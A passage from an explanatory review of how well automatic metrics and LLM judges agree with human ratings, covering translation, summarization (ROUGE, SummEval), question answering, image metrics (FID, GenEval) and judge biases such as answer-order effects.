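A metric can also work well in a language but poorly on a particular subject. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected human ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. Metrics trained on human ratings lost much of their accuracy on these translations, relative to overlap metrics and to metrics that use a language model but are not trained on ratings.

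Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, object that earlier comparisons of this sort changed several things at once. If the raters and translation systems differ between news and medicine, those differences might cause a drop in agreement even if the metric works equally well on both. They also dispute the assumption, made when comparing with overlap metrics, that BLEU works equally well on every subject.

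Their own study used the same raters and systems across all three kinds of text. Six systems translated English news, medical documents, and log entries by shift workers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants into German, Korean and Chinese. The logs are short, ungrammatical and full of abbreviations, and their translations had roughly twice as many errors per passage as translations of the news. The logs belong to a company, so the language models used as judges can't have seen them in training.

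When Schmidt and colleagues accounted for the inconsistency of individual raters, they found that the metrics agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with one another. On the chemical logs, agreement between people was 0.96, while the metrics' agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83. Without this adjustment, the metrics' item-level agreement with people reached 0.69 on the new subjects and was often within 0.04 of the agreement between two people. The figures were this close partly because raters' inconsistency lowers both and hides the difference between them. Averaging several ratings raised agreement between people by up to 0.11.

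Without the human figure, 0.83 might look like a success, since it is higher than most results from WMT 2025. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a metric's agreement with human ratings to the agreement between people on the same texts, especially when comparing subjects. The WMT averages are also hard to judge without a figure for how well a second person would have done.

The metrics mostly erred by scoring translations of the unfamiliar texts too low, by up to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant error would not affect a choice between two systems, but it would mislead anyone who used a fixed score to decide which translations need correction. The metrics also sometimes scored the openly available systems too high relative to others, which does affect the choice. These problems were worst in metrics trained on ratings, while a prompted GPT-4o was more robust.

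The study tested only metrics that work without references, so it did not include BLEU or COMET-22. The high agreement between people may be partly due to the choice of systems, since one of the six was specially trained on the company's logs and may have been easy to tell apart from the others. The news and medical ratings are public, but the company's data are not, so other researchers can't check the result for the chemical logs.

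### WMT 2026

The next round took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings on automatic evaluation under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This fits an earlier result in *CompactQE* by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, who prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark the errors and suggest corrections in one step. At the system level, these models agreed with people better than traditional neural metrics did. A company with confidential texts can run such a model on its own computers, which matters more to it than a small gain in accuracy.

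The 2026 figures will not be directly comparable with those from 2025 because the organisers changed both the human ratings and the references. The 2026 task covers 21 language pairs and uses a new rating method called contrastive ESA (WMT26, 2026), in which the rater can see several translations of the same text on one screen (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). This should make scores for competing translations easier to compare, but a rater may judge an average translation harshly because it appears beside an excellent one.

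The change in references may matter more. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch. In 2026, they were either corrected machine translations or translations generated and selected automatically. A corrected translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced the draft, so BLEU and chrF may favour that system and others like it. If overlap metrics do worse in 2026 than in 2025, the change in references could be the reason.

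WMT also added a task in which metrics classify passages as error-free or not, so that people can publish the error-free ones without checking them. The organisers score this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends on the share of positive cases. A metric could therefore score much lower for Northern Sámi, where flawless translations are probably rare, than for German, even if its error rates were the same for both languages.

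## Agreement with human ratings for summaries, answers and images

A metric that agrees with human ratings of translations may not do so in other tasks. Two good translations of a sentence must say the same thing, but two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and two good pictures of a dog may share only their subject.

### How ROUGE works

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the standard metric for summaries. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and it covers several measures that compare a machine-written summary with one or more written by people. The most common are ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L:

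ROUGE-N recall = N-word sequences shared with the reference / N-word sequences in the reference

ROUGE-L recall = length of the longest common subsequence / number of words in the reference

A common subsequence is a series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". The first two summaries below come from Lin's slides.

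| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| police never killed the gunman | 4/4 | 2/3 | 4/4 |

The first two summaries have the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, even though the gunman does the killing in the second. ROUGE-L separates them by word order. But all three scores are highest for the last summary, which denies that the event happened. ROUGE is therefore useful only if summaries that share more words with the reference also tend to be better, which has to be checked against human ratings.

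### SummEval

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, made the best-known check. They took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and collected summaries by 16 models from 2017 to 2019. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
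- fluency: the quality of individual sentences
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content

The table gives system-level Kendall correlations with the experts' ratings. The reference-based metrics used 11 references per article, far more than most datasets provide.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
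| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

One model appears in two versions, so there are 17 systems and 136 pairs. ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.07 for coherence means it put 73 pairs in the experts' order and 63 in the opposite order. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 17 systems the correlation for a metric unrelated to quality would have a standard deviation of about 0.18.

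The translation metrics chrF and METEOR have the highest correlations for three of the four aspects, so the task a metric was made for is a poor guide to where it works. The last row measures how much a system copies from the article. It is not meant as a quality metric, but it still correlates with consistency at 0.65, because copied passages are rarely false and most models of that period copied heavily. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that copying also explains ROUGE-3's correlation of 0.71, since long matches are more likely when a summary copies. If so, the correlation would probably be lower for models that paraphrase accurately.

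Some of the misrankings are large. LEAD-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, got human ratings of 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance. Bottom-Up, a neural network that writes its own sentences, got 2.73 and 3.38 but had the higher ROUGE-L score, 0.38 against 0.36.

Poor references may be part of the reason. Many of the dataset's original references are bullet points from the news sites, run together into a paragraph. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, a lower score than 12 of the 17 systems received. When a metric compares summaries with these references, a system can lose points for writing better than they do.

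The ratings have problems too. In the first round, the experts' agreement was only 0.41 (Krippendorff's alpha). It rose to 0.71 after they looked at one another's scores and reconsidered the summaries on which they differed most. The crowd workers' agreement was 0.49, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so validating ROUGE against the crowd workers' ratings could have led to a different conclusion.

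The instructions given to raters also affect agreement. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compares several ways of collecting ratings for summaries of the same kind of news. One version of BERTScore had a system-level correlation with human ratings of 0.63 when people compared each summary with a reference, but −0.49 under another procedure. The first result is partly expected, because BERTScore also compares summaries with references.

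### Newer models and different references

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, looked at summarization papers from three language conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. They then tested how much such metrics depend on who wrote the reference summary.

When each human summary of a SummEval article was scored against the other human summaries of that article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores differed by about 35 points out of 100 on average. The scores of the machine summaries of an article differed by less than 20 points. The choice of reference writer can therefore affect the score more than the choice of system.

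Most datasets have only one reference per article, so Casola and colleagues tested whether a single reference gives a stable ranking. They drew one reference per article at random, ranked the 16 older models, and repeated this 100 times. The average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was 0.49 for ROUGE-1, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems switched order between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.39 for BLEU, 0.68 for BERTScore, 0.78 for METEOR and 0.79 for BLEURT, a learned metric. The version of ROUGE that takes the best match among several references needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one.

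Stability is a form of reliability, so it doesn't show that METEOR or BLEURT ranks summaries correctly. Ranking summaries by length would also be perfectly stable, because length doesn't depend on the reference.

To check the metrics' validity on newer systems, Casola and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, summarize 48 documents of 12 kinds. Three master's students rated the summaries. At the item level, the metrics correlated weakly with human ratings on SummEval, and more weakly or not at all on the new summaries.

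The best metric also depended on the aspect being rated and the number of references. On SummEval, BERTScore correlated best with every aspect except consistency, for which METEOR and one form of ROUGE did better. BLEURT did worse than ROUGE with a single reference but better with more. On the new summaries, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlations.

The two tests also differ in their documents, raters and number of systems, so they do not establish that the metrics fail on modern models. Quality varied less among the four language models, whose average coherence ran from 4.42 to 4.75, than among the older systems, where it ran from 2.28 to 4.18.

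A narrow range of quality lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings even if the metric's errors stay the same size. Suppose the human ratings are perfect, and the metric's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1² + 1²), or 0.71. If all the summaries become good and the standard deviation of their quality shrinks to 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.3/√(0.3² + 1²), or 0.29. The metric is no worse than before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller, which is still a problem for a developer choosing between two good models.

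### Answers to questions

*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) tested overlap metrics on three question-answering datasets. NarrativeQA contains questions about the plots of books and films. SemEval's questions are about everyday situations, and the researchers converted them from multiple choice to free-form answers. ROPES covers causes and effects, and systems answer its questions by picking out words from the text.

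Chen and colleagues trained one model for each dataset and took 500, 300 and 500 of its answers respectively. Two of them rated how closely each answer matched the reference in content. These are the Spearman correlations between the ratings and the metrics:

| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | not tested |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | not tested |
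| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 0.62 | 0.44 | not tested |
| F1 over shared words | not tested | not tested | 0.59 |

BERTScore ranked second among these metrics on NarrativeQA and last on SemEval. Chen and colleagues expected overlap metrics to do worse on SemEval because its answers often share few words with the text. BERTScore fell furthest, which is more surprising because it compares meanings.

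In one example, the question asks who comes to pick up a package, the reference answer is "drug dealers", and the model's answer is "two men". In the story, the two men are drug dealers, so the raters gave the answer full marks, but its ROUGE-L and METEOR scores were both 0. A metric that compares only the two answers can't detect that they describe the same people. Chen and colleagues added the question and the story to BERTScore's input, but this raised the correlation by only about 0.01.

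The opposite error occurs in ROPES, where a typical question offers a choice between "tip A" and "tip B". The wrong answer, "tip A", received an F1 of 0.66. Half of its words match the correct answer, which should give 0.5, but the usual scoring program deletes "a" as an article. This shortens the answer to "tip", which has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2 against "tip B".

The correlations are probably lower than they would be over all answers because, to see how the metrics score inexact matches, Chen and colleagues removed answers that matched a reference exactly. In ROPES, the raters gave the lowest mark to about 400 of the remaining 500 answers. Since only one model answered the questions in each dataset, the study can't show whether the metrics would rank several models correctly.

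### Conflicting results over time

Six years later, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how metrics had performed after their inventors first reported good agreement with people. The review included no new ratings and is most useful for the contradictions it brings together.

For news summaries, a 2013 study found that ROUGE-1 was the weakest variant and ROUGE-4 the strongest. A 2016 study of scientific articles found that ROUGE-3 was the strongest, and a 2017 study found that ROUGE-1 agreed best with people. Researchers also disagree about what overlap metrics measure. One group concluded in 2005 that these metrics were better suited to judging adequacy (whether a text conveys the right content) than fluency, while another found in 2009 that most of them correlated more strongly with fluency than with accuracy.

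These findings may all be correct for the data behind them. SummEval alone produces a similar disagreement, because ROUGE-3 is the best ROUGE variant for consistency and ROUGE-4 is the best for coherence. Chance also contributes to the disagreement. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that found wide confidence intervals around the correlations between summarization metrics and human ratings.

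The review also finds patterns that recur across tasks. A 2017 study of text generation found that metrics could detect poor systems but had trouble separating average ones from good ones. For weather forecasts, most metrics agreed more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. In a test on programs for cyberattacks, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 failed to estimate whether the code was correct. Exact match and the number of edits needed to reach the reference agreed best with human ratings. One wrong character can make code fail, which may explain why stricter comparisons did better.

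Oliva and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose metrics for each task rather than search for a single perfect one. This seems right, but a developer with a new task may have no agreement study to consult. They also criticize the validation of Ragas, a set of metrics for systems that answer from retrieved documents, for using only two annotators. Two may be enough if they agree closely, as Chen and colleagues' raters did (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 to 0.96). The number and variety of rated answers would then matter more than the number of annotators.

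### How the Fréchet Inception Distance works

Image generators often have no reference for each output. A system trained on photographs of bedrooms should produce new bedrooms, not copies of particular ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) therefore compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones:

1. Take a large sample of each, usually 50,000 images.
2. Run every image through Inception-V3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Keep the 2,048 numbers, or features, that it computes just before choosing a category.
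3. Calculate the mean of each feature over the real images (μᵣ) and over the generated ones (μ_g).
4. Calculate the covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together (Σᵣ and Σ_g).
5. Combine them:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of means. The second term, in which Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, grows as the covariances differ. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 indicates identical means and covariances.

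With one feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has an FID of 1, and a generator whose images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has the same score. The first generator's images differ from the real ones on average, and the second's vary too little, but an FID of 1 doesn't show which fault is present.

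The score can also miss a fault completely. If half the real images have a feature value of 3 and half have 7, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2. A generator that mostly produces values near 5, which no real image has, could match both and get a perfect 0.

### Human judgements of realism

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID and 16 other metrics with human judgements. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, covering four datasets of small pictures of objects (CIFAR10), ImageNet images, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one image and said whether it was real or generated. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more realistic images.

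Outside CIFAR10, no common metric based on Inception-V3 correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied for first on faces. But generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, often had better FIDs.

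"Strong" here means a correlation of at least 0.5 that is also statistically significant. With only eight bedroom models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant, so failing this test doesn't show that FID is worthless. FID consistently disadvantages diffusion models, which is better evidence of a fault.

FID covers diversity as well as realism, but a person who sees one image at a time can judge only realism. Stein and colleagues therefore checked whether diffusion models had worse FIDs because their images were too similar. A separate measure of diversity within each ImageNet category did not support this explanation. GigaGAN, for example, was further from the diversity of the real images than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID.

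FID's disagreement with human ratings seems to come mainly from the Inception-V3 features it uses. Other ways of calculating the distance from the same features gave nearly the same rankings. Inception-V3 learned to recognize ImageNet's categories, and its features leave out much that people notice. When Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected FID, the important regions in portraits were usually outside the face.

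They propose keeping the formula but replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied set of images without category labels. With DINOv2 features, the distance correlated strongly with human judgements. The diffusion model DiT has a setting that makes its images more realistic but less varied. Images made with this setting fooled people more often but got a worse DINOv2 score because they were less varied. For someone who needs varied images, the DINOv2 score would be a better guide than the human error rate.

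Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 from nine networks that they compared using the same human data. The best performer in such a comparison tends to look somewhat better than it is, so the proposal needs testing on models and ratings that were not used to make the choice.

### A score that drifted

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) introduced GenEval to do this, using 553 short prompts that specify objects, colours, numbers and positions. An object detector looks for the requested objects, a second model checks their colours, and a formula calculates their positions from the detector's bounding boxes. At its release, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images. Two annotators agreed with each other on 88%, so there seemed to be little room for improvement.

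Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the check with eight image models released from 2022 to 2025. Three people judged each image, which came to 23,226 judgements in all. The table shows the percentage of images that matched the prompt, according to GenEval and according to the majority of the three people:

| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
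| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The scores differ by about 3 points or less for the two oldest models, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. An error this large matters because researchers often claim progress on GenEval from gains of 2 or 3 points.

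GenEval had stayed the same while the images it scored changed. Its object detector was trained on an older photo collection in which dining tables are usually shown from above, surrounded by chairs. It detected the table in a picture by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in one by Bagel. The position formula causes similar errors, because an image of a suitcase under a table can fail when the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

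New models do not all lose the same number of points under GenEval, so their ranking changes. GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people scored Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel. With 553 images per model, the difference in human ratings is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

GenEval still ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did, but only 8 of 15 pairs when six models worked from longer, rewritten prompts, as current systems often do. However, people scored four of the six between 94.8% and 96.7%, and differences that small could be chance. GenEval had become too easy to separate the best models, regardless of how good its detector was.

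Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". People judged that the best model got only 35.8% of them completely right. The new metric, Soft-TIFA, uses a model that can answer questions about images to estimate the probability that each part of the prompt is shown correctly, then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities. One clear mistake lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary mean. If the probabilities for "pigs", "pink" and "three" are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

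The drift continues with newer judge models. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of the Qwen vision model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, with an older metric that asks a single question about the whole prompt. Each version agreed well with people about images from generators released before it, but less well about images from later ones. Splitting the single question into separate ones reduced the decline, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it may reappear over a longer period.

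Later papers suggest that the problem with the original GenEval has continued. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for making images follow prompts more closely, used the language model GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, but nobody confirmed its decisions by hand. The check also couldn't find false approvals, since it covered only images marked wrong. *DynEval* (2026) shows errors by GenEval and three other metrics, including trouble with counting and with words such as "not". These examples are less informative about how often such errors occur, because the paper uses them to promote a rival metric.

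Some researchers now report scores from two judge models. A second judge protects against quirks of the first, but both may misjudge a new style of image in the same way. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses two judges and also estimates how much scores vary between random images for the same prompts. With one image per prompt, the standard error was about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging four images cut these to 0.6 and 1.2.

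### Weak item scores and useful rankings

Defenders of automatic metrics can reply that most of these studies use too strict a test, since random errors on single items cancel in a system's average. Suppose a metric scores the better system's summary higher only 55% of the time, and its errors on different articles are independent. The probability that it ranks the better system higher overall is about 84% with 100 articles and about 99.9% with 1,000. A metric with an item-level correlation close to zero can therefore rank systems nearly perfectly.

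A metric can rank systems well even when its scores are useless as estimates of how often they succeed. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.72 between ROUGE-L and human ratings of relevance on CNN/DailyMail articles, which corresponds to ordering about 86% of pairs of systems as the human ratings did. Soft-TIFA put 26 of 28 pairs of image models in the same order as people did, but it gave Gemini 44.6 points, while people judged 31.0% of its images to be completely right.

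Averaging over many items does not remove a metric's consistent bias, for example towards a certain style. FID scores sets of images rather than single images, and it still ranked GANs too high with 50,000 images per model. In SummEval, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.24. SummEval covered the same kind of articles and the same aspect as the study by Zhang and colleagues, but with different systems and raters.

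Several of these failures appear when the systems being compared are of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed better with human ratings within each group of models than across groups. FID is less reliable for comparing GANs with diffusion models, and GenEval for comparing older generators with newer ones. These results support the suspicion, which Reiter could not test for BLEU, that a metric compares systems fairly only if they work in similar ways. They also mean that a metric is least dependable when someone uses it to show that a new kind of system beats an old one.

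Even among similar systems, a difference in scores has to be large enough to indicate which system people prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that when one language model led another by more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L, people usually preferred it. The four language models that Casola and colleagues tested on SummEval articles had ROUGE-L scores between 0.316 and 0.328, so by that rule the differences were too small to indicate which model people would prefer.

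## Language models as judges

LLM judges need no training on human ratings and often no reference, so they can score open-ended tasks, such as chat, that overlap metrics handle badly. Prompted models were also the best at ranking translation systems at WMT 2025. The usual argument for relying on LLM judges is that they agree with people as often as people agree with one another. This is true for some tasks, but on others they agree with people much less often than that.

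### How a judge produces a score

Most judges work in four steps:

1. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the original question, the output and the criteria. Many prompts add a rubric, which describes what deserves each score, and some add a reference answer.
2. The prompt asks either for a score for one output or for the better of two. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call these single-wise and pair-wise evaluation.
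3. The judge writes a verdict, often with reasons, and a program extracts the score or the choice from the text.
4. The program averages the scores or counts the wins to get a figure for each system.

Comparing two answers directly can reveal small differences that scoring each answer separately misses, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Some metrics combine several verdicts. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric that checks an answer against a reference using two prompts, which present the two texts in different orders. Each prompt produces a score of 0, 2 or 4, and the metric divides the scores by 4 and averages them, so scores of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

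A verdict can't be extracted when the judge refuses to answer or ignores the required format. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) replaced such responses with random labels, which lowers the measured agreement with people of a judge that often refuses. If a judge matches people on 90% of the yes-or-no questions it answers but refuses a fifth of all questions, its measured agreement is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

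### The 2023 agreement study

The claim that language model judges match people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing and mathematics, each with a follow-up question. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes, each for the better of two answers or for a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

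These are the rates of agreement for the first question:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The well-known figure of "over 80%" comes from the first row, which leaves out 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. The other row includes them. According to the vote counts, GPT-4 and the person picked opposite winners in about 10% of all 1,343 comparisons, and in about 24% one of them called a tie and the other picked a winner. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether the answers differed in quality.

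Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots. With ties excluded, it went from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early model without chat training, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a developer compares two versions of one system.

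Zheng and colleagues found similar agreement on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Across about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4's judgments matched the visitors' 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Chance inflates the agreement between a judge and a person, just as it does between two people, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

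κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives an extreme example of high agreement that was no better than chance. A judge and one of the study's authors labelled 105 model responses as faithful or unfaithful descriptions, and they agreed on 102, or 97.1%. The judge called every response faithful, so it missed all three that the author considered unfaithful. Chance agreement is (102/105) × (105/105) + (3/105) × (0/105), which is also 97.1%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.

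Suppose a better judge finds two of the three unfaithful responses and wrongly flags one faithful response. Raw agreement rises by only one point, to 98.1%. Chance agreement is now (102/105)² + (3/105)², or 94.4%, and kappa is 0.66. The example also shows that kappa can depend on one or two items when a label is rare. Including more unfaithful responses in the check addresses this problem.

The same raw agreement figure can thus mean different things. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a study of judges for models that use software tools, one pair of judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.61, which implies that they would have agreed on about 73% by chance. Human raters have the same problem. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three people who marked whether texts contained commercial issues agreed 90% of the time, but their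 Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found that kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but they left ties out of raw agreement and apparently included them in kappa. If chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.67 with ties included. Ties would then account for about half of this judge's gap and chance for the rest.

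By the same calculation, the 63% agreement between two people in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, so they were close to the human level on MT-Bench. The best judge was hardly ahead of GPT-4 in 2023, whose 66% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Judges may have little room to improve on this benchmark because the human votes are so inconsistent.

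### Where judges match people

MT-Bench covers one kind of judgement, a general preference between chatbot answers. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items, giving the models the human raters' original instructions where these were available. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the best or joint-best average. The last column shows how closely a single person agreed with the pooled human ratings.

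| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Conversation (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |

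GPT-4o matched the human level on the first three tasks and fell far below it on the last two. People agreed reasonably well about the conversations, so the tasks' difficulty for people does not explain this pattern. No model was best at everything. On graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, which matters if models are meant to replace experts as judges.

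The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at some of this work. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose labels record which of two answers is objectively correct. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 on JudgeBench, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 0.88. On MT-Bench their kappas were almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.49. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that does well on preferences can therefore be a poor choice for checking facts or mathematics. The researchers switched off or limited reasoning for most of the reasoning models, so these models might do better in normal use.

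A reference answer makes correctness easier to judge. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade a pair of answers to each of ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. When the researchers had it solve each problem in a separate prompt and gave it that solution as a reference, it failed 3 times.

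Han and colleagues report some of the most favourable results, possibly because they gave every judge a reference. They compared 54 judges with three experts on 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about documents. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80, and 27 of the judges fell within or above the human range. Several of the best were fairly small open models.

They warn against validating a judge by correlation alone. In one of their examples, a judge scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores, but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge could still rank systems correctly if it lowered every system's scores by the same amount.

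Model judges tend to do worse when the criterion is subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, the correlation between a judge and a person was 88% of the correlation between two people. For two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%. The judges agreed with one another more than with people, so a consensus among judges is weak evidence that people would agree.

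The effects of changing the prompt are hard to predict. Oliva and colleagues cite a study in which asking judges to explain their ratings significantly improved the correlation with human ratings. But Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples or rewording the instructions.

### The order of the answers

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer each first question in MT-Bench twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders:

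| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

A model's judgment can depend on the answers' labels as well as their positions. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so part of its preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test exaggerates these biases for ordinary use, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

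More recent figures come from Norman and colleagues, who swapped the order of answers from different sources. The table shows how often the verdict changed:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

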